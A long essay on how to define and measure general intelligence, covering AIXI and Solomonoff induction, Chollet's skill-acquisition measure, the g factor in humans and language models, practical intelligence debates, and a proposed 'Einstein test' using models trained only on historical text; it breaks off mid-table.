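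4. It takes the first action of the best plan, and starts again when the next observation arrives.

Suppose AIXI plays the switching game and has made the same opening moves as the learner, earning 0, 0, 0.1 and 0. Two of the programs that fit this history are "reward every switch", at 5 bits, and "give a reward in round three only", at 8 bits. If these were the only two, the shorter would have eight times the weight of the longer, and so a probability of 8/9. Switching then has an expected reward of 8/9 × 0.1, or about 0.09, and staying has an expected reward of 0. AIXI switches, receives 0.1, and rules out the second program.

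AIXI gets the top score almost by definition. An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward when environments are drawn with probabilities 2^(−K), and AIXI chooses the actions that maximize that expected reward.

The predicting half of AIXI is Solomonoff's theory from the 1960s. If some program generates a sequence of 0s and 1s, Solomonoff's method makes only a limited number of wrong predictions, however long the sequence runs, and the limit is proportional to the length of the shortest such program. The method also favors unified theories. In the invented figures for Newton's theory, one program for the planets and the falling stones is 250 bits shorter than two separate ones, so it gets 2²⁵⁰ times their weight. AIXI doesn't need instructions to look for theories, because good predictions lead to reward. In the ideal case, the agent that is best at reaching goals therefore contains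 a perfect finder of short explanations.

Deutsch would not accept this as creativity, since AIXI never makes a conjecture. It goes through a list of all programs, which no real mind could do. AIXI is not computable, because Kolmogorov complexity (K) is not. An explanation that brings no reward also has no value for AIXI. Legg and Hutter describe an enormously complicated environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so an agent that understands it fully scores no higher than one that does nothing.

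### Whether competence requires a theory

An agent can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score without finding any explanations. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) use a version of the measure that gives later rewards less weight, so almost all the score comes from the first k rounds. Someone who had AIXI could therefore record its moves for those rounds in a table and build an agent that only looks them up. If the environment can send four possible signals per round, the table needs about a million entries for ten rounds and about a trillion for twenty. The philosopher Ned Block made a similar point in 1981 with an imagined machine that holds a conversation by looking up stored replies. Legg and Hutter answer that they do not care how an agent works inside, as long as it succeeds. That is consistent, but it means we cannot tell from their score whether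 an agent finds theories.

According to a theorem in *General agents contain world models* (2025), any agent that does nearly as well as possible on a varied enough set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof shows how to recover that model from the agent's choices. Suppose a worn button works on some unknown share of presses. An experimenter offers the agent a choice between two goals, "at most k successes in 100 presses" and "more than k", and repeats the offer with different values of k. If the agent switches from the second goal to the first when k reaches 70, the button works about 70 per cent of the time. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n measures how much planning the goals require, so making n a hundred times larger makes the estimate ten times as accurate. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial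 Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent sees only in part, and to less general agents.

Broad competence therefore requires accurate prediction, but a predictive model need not be a unified theory. A list of the probability of every outcome of every action would satisfy the theorem, and so would an accurate table of planetary positions, even though neither includes a law of gravity.

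### Habits and theories when computing is limited

AIXI can afford to work everything out from first principles. A real system pays for its thinking in time and energy, so a stored answer may be better than a theory. Suppose an office system routes incoming requests to five departments and earns 10 points for each correct choice. (All the numbers are invented.)

A system that runs on habit stores the right department for every kind of request and earns 10 points a round. After twenty rounds the company reorganises, and the stored answers are then right only one time in five, by luck, for an average of 2 points. A system that builds theories starts with no stored answers. It experiments for ten rounds, earning 2 points in each, to work out how the company divides its work. It then chooses correctly every time, minus 1 point a round for the extra computing. After the reorganisation it needs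 only three rounds of experiment, because it has already worked out what to check. A mixed system uses the stored answers until they begin to fail, then spends ten rounds working out a theory.

| System | First 20 rounds | 20 rounds after the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | 200 | 40 | 240 |
| Theorist | 110 | 159 | 269 |
| Mixed | 200 | 110 | 310 |

The theorist overtakes the system that runs on habit sixteen rounds after the company reorganises, and would never catch up without the reorganisation. The mixed system does best, but it earns the same as the habit system in the first twenty rounds, so no one could tell the two apart by testing them on familiar requests.

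Researchers disagree about whether such limits belong in the definition of intelligence. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) compares Legg and Hutter's definition with that of the AI researcher Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt while "operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Legg and Hutter consider the requirement of limited resources superfluous or wrong. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they write, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. But a system with no limits on computing would not need to choose between habit and theory, and that choice is much of the difference between the imagined office system and the physics system.

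### Scoring how a system learns

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that tests of skill measure the wrong thing, because developers can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge of the task or adding training data. His example is a program that stores situations with the right action for each and, in a new situation, takes the action stored for the most similar one. With unlimited data, it could master any video game, but mastering one would not help it learn another. He compares it with OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

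Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The definition has four parts. Scope is the range of tasks. Priors are whatever the system knows about them before it starts. Experience is what it encounters while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test situations differ from the practice ones. In his formal set-up, the system first practises and produces a program for the task, and the examiner then tests that program on new situations without the system. He compares the system to an engineer and the program to what the engineer writes down, and attributes the intelligence to the engineer.

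A much simplified version of the score divides generalisation difficulty by the sum of prior knowledge and experience, all measured in bits. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 100 bits, and both start with 50 bits of relevant prior knowledge. The one that needs 150 bits of experience scores 100/200, or 0.5. The one that needs 9,950 bits scores 100/10,000, or 0.01. A system that has seen all the test situations during training scores zero, because the test then requires no generalisation.

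To keep comparisons between people and machines fair, Chollet wants tests to assume only the knowledge that infants seem to have from birth: that objects persist and move as wholes, that some of them pursue goals, and the basics of number and geometry. He does not claim that such tests measure intelligence in an absolute sense. He thinks human minds are "general" only in the limited way that human bodies are. Bodies can climb mountains and play basketball, although they did not evolve for either, but they could not survive on Venus.

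Chollet's definition belongs to the breadth view, but it favours something close to small-scale synthesis, because learning a task from a few examples requires finding the rule behind them. A lookup table, by contrast, can score well on Legg and Hutter's measure. Chollet's definition is a poor guide to what a system can do today. A newly trained clerk who learns quickly may be more intelligent in his sense than a veteran, but less fit to run the payroll. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. Chollet presents his definition as a useful one among many. In 2019 he also judged that neural networks generalised only to situations close to their training data, though he allowed that later methods might do better. Later systems' results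 on ARC bear on that judgement.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, starts from the fact that humans have mastered an enormous variety of things for which evolution gave them no instinct, even though they share about 95 per cent of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains only about three times as large. Any definition of general intelligence has to explain this. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Yudkowsky calls whatever produces this difference between humans and other animals "general intelligence", without assuming what it is.

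He distinguishes it from the general factor, the statistical factor behind the correlations between people's scores on different mental tests, because that factor describes differences within one species. Someone who wanted to build the first aeroplane would have asked how birds fly at all, since finding out why some pigeons fly faster than others would have taught them little. He also separates generality from human-level performance, because a machine could have a wide range and still be weaker than a person at everything.

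His explanation is that very different tasks share hidden parts. Sailing a ship and forging a sword both require people to control their movements and correct errors as they go, so a brain that gets better at these skills gets better at both tasks. More specifically, on his account, general intelligence is the ability to learn models of many domains and make plans that cross between them. DeepMind's AlphaGo could plan only within the rules of Go. A general system trying to win might learn that its opponent was a person who would play worse without sleep, and plan to wake him with a telephone call at night. Such a plan requires explanations of people and telephones as well as the skill to act on them, so his account combines explanation and skill, which the two views separate.

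The comparison with chimpanzees is good evidence that something makes humans better at many things at once, but weaker evidence that this something is a single ability inside one head. People also have language and thousands of years of other people's discoveries, and no individual could design a space probe without them. Yudkowsky says there is a set of factors, but not how many. He thinks the real disagreement is over how closely related different abilities are. Driving a red car takes no skill beyond driving a blue one, but programs came to play superhuman Go without learning to do anything else. We need evidence to tell whether finding theories and running an office are as closely related as driving the two cars.

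### The choice of language

K(μ) depends on the programming language, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Changing the language affects compression by at most a fixed number of bits and prediction by at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter proved that no such limit holds for AIXI.

They imagine an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows some fixed policy, such as doing nothing, but gives zero reward forever after the agent first departs from it. They then choose a language in which this environment has such a short description that it gets, say, ten times the weight of all normal environments together. If doing nothing has an expected reward of 0.2, AIXI will do nothing. It assigns any other action a 10/11 chance of ending all reward, so that action's expected reward is at most 1/11, or 0.09. Since AIXI never departs from the policy, it never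 collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Yet the rigged language makes normal programs only about four bits longer, which would hardly matter for compressing files.

It follows that an AIXI built with one language can get almost the lowest possible score when the examiner uses another, and that with a suitable language, an agent that does nothing can get almost the highest. Legg and Hutter had expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents as long as the reference machine was simple. But no one has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are simple or natural. Markus Müller looked for a natural weighting of all machines and found that none exists. Requiring short translations from some standard machine only moves the problem to the choice of standard. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Adding a drive to explore helps,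 but the agent then has to try actions it has good reason to think disastrous.

This result limits how far the two views agree in the ideal case. A scientist who only watches the sky gets the same data whatever she believes, so a bad starting assumption leads her to make only a limited number of errors. But an agent chooses what to try based on its assumptions, and what it tries determines what it sees. It can therefore be good at explaining the data it has and still fail to gather the data it needs.

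In practice, nobody can apply the measure directly to real agents, as *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating it by testing agents on a large sample of randomly generated programs, but the estimate still depends on the choice of programming language.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that any two optimisation methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. Similarly, half of all binary sequences that begin 0, 1, 0, 1 continue with 0 and half with 1, so if every sequence is equally likely, no method can guess the next digit better than chance. Some critics have concluded from this that universal intelligence is impossible.

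Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem requires equal weights, which their measure does not use. If "repeat 01" takes 5 bits and "repeat 01, but break the pattern at the fifth digit" takes 9, the first has sixteen times the weight and an intelligent agent should bet on 0. This answers the theorem as stated, but Chollet concludes from it that learning always depends on assumptions, so every learner suits some problems better than others. Still, the class of problems with some regularity is very wide and includes both physics and office work.

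### LeCun, Hassabis and "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"

Yann LeCun's denial that general intelligence exists led to a public quarrel in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said on a podcast that human generality is an illusion and that people are bad at chess because they lack the memory to search through many lines of play. Chollet's paper contains better evidence for the same claim. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, which is similar to finding their way around. But when researchers asked them for the longest route, they did worse than one of the simplest rules a computer can follow.

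Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he argued that a general system can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He considers human brains and today's large AI models to be approximately such systems. He also found it telling that people invented everything from chess to the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

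In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) respond with an argument about efficiency. Even if brains could compute anything in principle, they say, finite memory, time and attention limit them to a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, a grid of 40 black or white dots can show about 1.1 trillion pictures. Storing an arbitrary sorting of those pictures into two groups takes one bit per picture, or about 137 gigabytes, and with 60 dots it takes about a million times as much.

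Hassabis and LeCun are each right about something, but neither point settles the matter. Hassabis's argument from computability is too weak, because a programmable calculator with unlimited memory would also count as general. Like Deutsch's argument, it ignores how long learning takes. But nearly all the problems in LeCun's vast space are arbitrary lists with no pattern, which any mind could learn only by memorising them. Failing at those does not make people narrow in any sense that matters to an employer or a physicist. Hassabis's other argument, from what people have invented, is stronger and close to Yudkowsky's.

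Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a definition of AGI should be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and that the usual ones fail at least one of these tests. They say that Legg and Hutter's is not feasible with finite resources, that Hassabis's is inconsistent because it uses "general" for what humans happen to do, and that nobody can assess OpenAI's because the list of jobs keeps growing. They propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. They expect this approach to produce specialists in practice, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and they advise against using the same AI for tasks as different as protein folding and laundry.

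The proposal is close to Chollet's, as they acknowledge, except that they reject both the word "general" and human performance as the benchmark. They don't say what makes a task useful, and a measure of learning speed still needs a list of tasks to learn. They argue for specialists partly on the grounds that a fixed amount of energy, spread over infinitely many tasks, leaves none for each. That is true, but no one needs a system to do infinitely many tasks, and they acknowledge that learning several related tasks together can improve performance. Most importantly, a system that could learn to beat people at everything people do would have an extraordinary range, even if it weren't called general. It might produce one specialist for proteins and another for laundry, but both would get their skill from the same ability to learn.

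## Evidence from people: do the two abilities go together?

If finding theories and handling practical affairs draw on one ability, people who are good at one should tend to be good at the other. Psychologists have studied a closely related question for more than a century, but most of their tests take minutes and don't require people to come up with a new theory or do a month of office work.

### The general factor

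In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Later researchers found the same pattern in many cultures. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that neither helps to predict the other. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) gives the average correlation across a wide range of tests as about 0.45 to 0.50.

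Spearman proposed that every score has two parts. One depends on a general factor, g, that all the tests share, and the other is specific to the test. A test's loading is its correlation with g. If Spearman is right, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings, so a psychologist can work backwards from the correlations. Suppose that vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0.56, vocabulary and puzzles at 0.48, and arithmetic and puzzles at 0.42 (invented figures). Then

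(loading of vocabulary)² = 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64

Vocabulary therefore has a loading of 0.8, and the same calculation gives 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for puzzles. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variance, or spread, in that test's scores that g accounts for. The three squares are 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36, so on average g accounts for about half of the variance in a test's scores.

Three tests provide little evidence, because some set of loadings will nearly always fit their correlations. A fourth test provides a check. If a memory test correlates at 0.40 with vocabulary, its loading must be 0.5, and it should then correlate at 0.35 with arithmetic and 0.30 with puzzles. Factor analysis extends this to many tests at once by finding the loadings that best fit all their correlations. In human samples, g typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variance in test scores.

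Tests of similar kinds correlate more strongly than g alone predicts, so psychologists add further factors. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model has g at the top, about sixteen broad abilities below it, and many narrow skills at the bottom. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have built a score for AGI on this model. Fluid reasoning, one of the broad abilities, is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, such as working out which shape completes a pattern. Crystallised intelligence is the ability to understand and use what a culture has taught, and vocabulary tests measure it well. Einstein used both to develop general relativity, since he needed Riemann's geometry as well as his thought about the falling man.

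None of this establishes that g is a real mental capacity. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates g as a statistical regularity, which hardly anyone disputes, from g as a single capacity that causes the correlations. The regularity is solid, since versions of g from different sets of tests, assembled by different people, correlate with one another above 0.95. But several mechanisms could produce that regularity.

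In 1916, Godfrey Thomson described how test scores could correlate without any general ability. Suppose the mind contains 100 small, unrelated processes and each test uses a random 50 of them. Any two tests will share about 25 processes, and if all the processes count equally, their scores will correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5, which is close to what psychologists observe. Another account, mutualism, holds that abilities help each other grow. A child who reads well picks up more words, which makes reading easier and gives her more to reason with.

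Human abilities would go together on any of these accounts, so which one is right makes little practical difference for people, but it matters a great deal for machines. If g is one mechanism, building it into a machine gives the machine every ability that comes with it. If g comes from overlapping parts, or from the way abilities support each other in childhood, the abilities might not go together in a machine that has different parts and no childhood.

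### Practical intelligence

The psychologist Robert Sternberg thinks that ordinary intelligence tests miss much of what matters. *The Theory of Successful Intelligence* (Sternberg, 2005) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in life, within one's society, by making the most of one's strengths and making up for one's weaknesses. This requires analytical ability to judge ideas, creative ability to have them, and practical ability to carry them out and persuade others of their worth. Sternberg observes that virtually no one is good or bad at everything. For example, some lawyers build airtight arguments but never appear in court, while others perform well there but are weaker at analysis.

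Sternberg and his colleague Richard Wagner measured the practical part by testing tacit knowledge, which is what people need to know to succeed in a job but aren't taught. They described a situation at work, such as a new manager with too many tasks to finish in time, and asked people to rate possible responses. People scored higher the closer their ratings were to those of successful people in the field.

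In their 1985 samples of students, tacit knowledge had almost no correlation with a test of verbal reasoning. In their 1990 report on 45 managers at a leadership course, tacit knowledge correlated at about 0.6 with how well the managers ran a simulated company, compared with about 0.4 for IQ. Tacit knowledge and IQ again hardly correlated with each other. This evidence suggests that a person could be strong in one ability and ordinary in the other, like the imagined office system and physics system.

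Linda Gottfredson, who studies intelligence and work, rejected the whole case in *Dissecting Practical Intelligence Theory* (2003), concluding that its main empirical claims rest on an illusion of evidence and on selective reporting. One serious weakness is that the 1985 student samples averaged close to the maximum on the verbal test, at 45.3 and 46.2 out of 50, according to *is practical intelligence a real ability separate from general intelligence*, a chapter on the website of the test vendor RIOT IQ. When nearly everyone scores that high, the scores vary little and cannot correlate strongly with anything.

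The size of this effect is easy to work out. Suppose that two abilities correlate at 0.5 in the whole population, and a researcher tests a group whose scores on one of them are only a third as spread out. The standard formula gives

0.5 × ⅓ / √(1 − 0.5² + 0.5² × (⅓)²) = 0.19

In a group of 50 people, a correlation of 0.19 could easily come out as zero by chance. Brody (2003) raised the same objection to another of Sternberg's studies, in which schools nominated gifted pupils for a summer course at Yale. Sternberg had asked for pupils with any kind of gift, including non-academic ones, but Brody thought schools would probably choose academic pupils for a course that used a university textbook.

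Gottfredson's side relies on much larger samples. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter reviewed 85 years of research on hiring and estimated that the correlation between general mental ability and job performance was 0.51 among all applicants. Their estimate includes an upward correction for restricted range, because employers only see the performance of the people they hire. Restricted range also makes Sternberg's correlations too low. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviewers had corrected too much, and lowered the figure to 0.31, which means that ability scores account for about a tenth of the variance in job performance.

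Both camps make milder claims than their quarrel suggests. Gottfredson (1997) set out to show that g matters in everyday practical affairs, and her definition of intelligence, which Lubinski (2004) quotes, explicitly goes beyond book learning to include "catching on" and working out what to do. In *Academic and Practical Intelligence*, Grigorenko, Sternberg and colleagues accept that conventional tests predict performance to some degree in many situations, and they do not want practical tests to replace them. Sternberg also holds that the same mental processes serve all three of the abilities he proposes. In his account, people recognise a problem, define it, choose a strategy, monitor progress and judge the result, whether they are balancing accounts or building a theory. His evidence doesn't establish a separate practical ability, and the hiring research shows that test scores leave most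 of the differences between workers unexplained.

The two abilities separate more sharply in a patient whom the neurologists Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985. He was an accountant, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the front of his brain when he was 35. His IQ remained well above average, but he lost several jobs, went bankrupt in a bad business partnership and could take hours to decide where to eat. So even in people, a high test score doesn't guarantee competence in everyday life. But he had acquired his knowledge before his brain was damaged, so his case doesn't show that someone could develop one ability without the other.

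### Children who scored high at thirteen

Tests that last a few minutes cannot show who will make a discovery twenty years later. The best evidence on that comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded in 1971. According to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, the researchers planned to follow more than 5,000 people, in five groups, for 50 years. They found four of the groups by giving children of about twelve or thirteen the SAT, a test for students about to leave high school. The brightest children get nearly everything right on tests for their own age, and a harder test shows the differences between them. The fifth group consists of students at leading American graduate schools in science and engineering.

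*What We Know, Are Still Getting Wrong, and Have Yet to Learn* notes that early scores predicted achievements more than two decades later. *Sustained Attention in Intellectually Gifted Children Assessed Using a Continuous Performance Test* reports that children from the talent searches earned doctorates at 50 times the general rate. That figure applies to the most selective group, 320 children who scored in roughly the top one in 10,000.

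David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell reported in 2014 on a broader group of 1,650 people who had been in the top 1 per cent for mathematical reasoning at thirteen. By about the age of fifty they had published 7,572 research articles and 85 books and secured 681 patents. Among them, 4.1 per cent had tenure at a major research university, 2.3 per cent were senior executives at large or well-known companies, and 2.4 per cent were lawyers at major firms or organisations. A single test of mathematical reasoning had identified both future scientists and future managers, as one would expect if the abilities behind discovery and practical success overlap a good deal.

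The kind of ability also mattered, which a single general factor would not predict. In 2007 Gregory Park, Lubinski and Benbow compared the mathematical and verbal scores of 2,409 participants with their careers 25 years later. Those who were stronger in mathematics than in verbal reasoning were more likely to hold patents and work in science, while those who were stronger in verbal reasoning were more likely to write books or teach the humanities.

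However, patents usually protect practical devices, and ordinary research articles don't unify two fields. Discoveries on the scale of relativity are too rare for a study of 5,000 people to show who makes them. The researchers also cannot fully separate ability from opportunity, because a child who hears at thirteen that she is exceptional may get better teaching. Selecting people by test scores can also miss some who later do important work. In the 1920s Lewis Terman tested Californian children to find the most gifted, and did not select William Shockley or Luis Alvarez, who both later won the Nobel Prize in Physics.

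### Competence before physics

The history of the species is a stronger challenge to the synthesis view than any correlation. Anatomically modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years, and for 99.9 per cent of that time nobody had Newton's law of gravity. Yet people settled deserts, rainforests and the Arctic, built boats, hunted large animals and raised children who could do the same. If general intelligence consists in unifying bodies of knowledge, there is almost no sign of it for most of human history.

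The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people managed this through cumulative culture. Each generation learns what earlier ones worked out, adds small improvements and passes the result on. One of his examples is bitter manioc, a root that can release cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, separate the fibre and starch from the liquid, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but it doesn't prevent slow poisoning, which can take years to appear. Someone experimenting alone would probably drop the later steps as a waste of time. The full method works even if the people who follow it don't know why.

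This is hard to reconcile with Deutsch's view that people must guess what an action is for in order to copy it. A girl who learns to process manioc certainly guesses that the purpose is to make food, but that guess does not explain the two days of waiting. It is also hard to reconcile with a simple version of the breadth view, because much of the competence belongs to the community. One person in an unfamiliar forest without teachers would lose most of it.

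Theories also build on other people's work. Newton started from Kepler's laws, which Kepler had derived from Tycho Brahe's observations. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection independently, which suggests that the state of knowledge at the time helped lead them to it. A person as able as Newton who was born 40,000 years ago would have had no earlier work like Kepler's to start from, no algebra and no way to write a result down. We can therefore infer little about Stone Age brains from the lack of Stone Age physics.

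Deutsch himself replies by pointing to what he calls static societies, in which customs and beliefs change too slowly for anyone to notice within a lifetime. He argues that such societies survive by teaching their members not to criticise what they inherit. People had the full capacity to create explanations but used it to work out what others expected of them. This capacity began to produce steady progress only when some societies, above all in Europe from the Enlightenment on, came to tolerate criticism.

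This is consistent with the record, and the speed of change since 1687, without any change in the brain to explain it, supports the idea that people had the ability all along. It is harder to establish whether custom suppressed it. Small, scattered populations without writing would also have accumulated knowledge slowly, even if people criticised one another freely, and Henrich emphasises this explanation. On either account, counting new theories would have missed the ability in prehistoric people, so a machine that has produced no new theories might still have it.

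### The general factor in AI models

Researchers can run the same factor analysis on machines by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a mental test. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 language models from a public website and removed near-copies, which left 591. Scores on twelve tests, including arithmetic, history, law and medicine, were all positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, well above the human figure. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also finds a single strong factor, as does Krakauer's study. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) has the most recent data, taken from a public leaderboard as of 6 July 2026, and counts a model at two effort settings as two entries.

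| Source | Models | Tests | Variance the leading factor accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

Krakauer and Zhu used a method that gives somewhat higher figures, particularly when there are few tests. Even so, all four shares are larger than the 40 to 50 per cent typical of people.

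Zhu's analysis bears most directly on the dispute between Sternberg and Gottfredson, because four of its twelve benchmarks simulate paid work, such as professional assignments and customer service. These four correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another, and they did not form a separate factor under a rule Zhu had set in advance. When Zhu held out one of the four and predicted it from the average of the other eleven benchmarks, the prediction accounted for 77 per cent of the variance. Using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81 per cent with the best-fitting statistical method, but with other methods the average predicted better. Among current models, exam results are therefore a good guide to scores on simulated office tasks, but none of the twelve benchmarks requires a model to produce a new theory.

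A strong factor doesn't necessarily mean a single ability, however, because models differ enormously in size. Two skills could have nothing in common except that larger models are better at both. If size accounted for half the variance in each, they would correlate at √0.5 × √0.5, or 0.5, as high as the typical human figure. Kearns (2026) tested for this in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using 19 sets of reasoning questions. One factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the question sets shared, and it seemed to him to be largely a stand-in for model size. Controlling for size reduced the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. He points out that psychologists don't have this problem, because human minds don't differ a hundredfold in size.

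Companies rarely publish the size of their newest models, so Krakauer and Zhu corrected for release date instead. In Krakauer's data, the leading factor's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. In Zhu's, its share of the common variance fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, but the estimates are so uncertain that the true change could be zero. These corrections may remove too much, since newer models are better partly because their developers have found methods that improve many skills together. A substantial general factor remains even after the corrections.

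Another doubt is that shared training data could explain why models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Nearly all language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so a model that has learned more law has usually learned more medicine too, and it could score higher in both without being more intelligent. Developers also work to improve their models' scores on popular benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac therefore leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a system has already learned. Their tests were almost all verbal or mathematical, and none was a good test of fluid reasoning.

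Krakauer believes that the general factor is already breaking up. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released after September 2024, when companies began to sell models specially trained in step-by-step reasoning. But the later group contains only four models, and Zhu's much larger sample from 2026 shows no such drop. Krakauer also subtracts the general factor and finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24, but arithmetic nearly guarantees this result. The general factor is close to the average of the five scores, so the remainders must sum to roughly zero, and five numbers that sum to zero have an average correlation of about −1/4.

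More fundamentally, none of these figures can reveal a weakness that every member of a group shares, because correlations describe how members differ. Nearly everyone who can pass a law exam can also remember what they did last week, so examiners don't need to test for it. Language models can pass the exam without any such lasting memory. If every model in a sample lacks it, the general factor will look just as strong, and an employer who infers from exam results that the models have this ability, as she would with a human applicant, will be wrong about all of them.

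Developers can also build systems that have one ability without the others that people normally develop alongside it. A child learns to walk, talk and get on with others before she studies physics, but a company can train a system for a single skill. DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein structures with high accuracy but cannot hold a conversation.

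## Experiments: can models find laws they were not taught?

Ordinary benchmarks don't test whether a language model can produce a new theory, so a direct test has to give it some facts and withhold the theory that explains them. This is hard with a model trained on much of the internet, because every famous theory appears many times in its training data. If it derives E = mc², it may only be repeating what was in that data.

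To get around this, some researchers train a model only on books written before the theory was published. Others invent a world with laws that nobody has written about, or train a small model only on measurements and then look at what it has learned.

### The Einstein test

Hassabis described the best-known version at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said.

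The cutoff year matters a lot. Einstein stated the equivalence principle in 1907, so the system would already have read it. It would still have to find the right geometry and equations, which took Einstein years. But Zahavy, who thinks language models cannot make the original leap, concedes that one could probably derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions, The Decoder reports. A system could therefore pass Hassabis's test even if Zahavy is right. Testing the leap as well would require a cutoff of 1906.

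Researchers have since published a fuller protocol for a test of this kind:

1. The developers hand over the design of their system and its training procedure. A committee of experts then picks a past breakthrough, which the developers don't know in advance.
2. The committee assembles all the knowledge available before the breakthrough and nothing from after it. The system may train on this collection and consult it during the test. The testers check that it has had no other source.
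3. The testers tell the system which problem the scientists of the time faced.
4. A team of people acts as research assistants. If the system asks for an experiment that scientists of the period did or could have done, the team supplies the result. If the experiment was not feasible then, the system may design another approach, and the team carries it out.
5. The test ends when the system claims success, insists on a wrong answer or gives up. It passes if its theory is equivalent to the historical one or goes beyond it.

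The third step is the weakest, because a question can give away the answer. For special relativity, one suggested task is to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. But no experiment had shown this by 1905. Time dilation is a consequence of Einstein's theory, so a system asked to explain it has already been told the strangest part of the theory. It would be fairer to ask why nobody could detect the Earth's motion through the ether, which did puzzle physicists at the time. Even then, the testers would be using hindsight, because they would pick this puzzle out of many knowing that it led to relativity.

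The Yale physicist John Sous thinks the main difficulty lies here. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports his view that AI will do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard. For him, interesting physics begins when someone meets something confusing and builds a model to explain it. Deutsch would presumably discount a pass on the test for the same reason, since he wants to know how a thinker came to see a problem at all. The testers could instead give the system the whole literature of the period and ask it to choose its own problem, but it might then solve a different one, and nobody would know how to mark the result.

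Elon Musk has objected that the test is too hard, according to the Greek site NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. On this view, Einstein was an extreme exception among humans, so a machine that matched him would show superintelligence (ability far beyond the ordinary human level), not just AGI.

A machine that fails the test may still have general intelligence, since nearly every person would fail it too. Hassabis could answer that his definition of AGI includes what Einstein's brain could do, because it was a human brain. But passing the test would not be enough to meet that definition. The test is a poor way to define AGI. It is still a good way to find out whether a machine can produce a unifying theory, and Musk's objection does not affect that use.

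### Models that have read only old books

The test needs a capable model whose training data includes nothing from the past hundred years. Developers use the term "vintage models" for models trained only on historical text. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* describes an early example, a hobby project by a student named Hayk Grigorian. He trained the model on 90 gigabytes of text published in London between 1800 and 1875, and its output was not always coherent.

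Several larger ones now exist. In the table, parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it processes.

| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Tokens of text | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Hla's model | before 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 7 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | 7 |
| talkie | end of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 20 |

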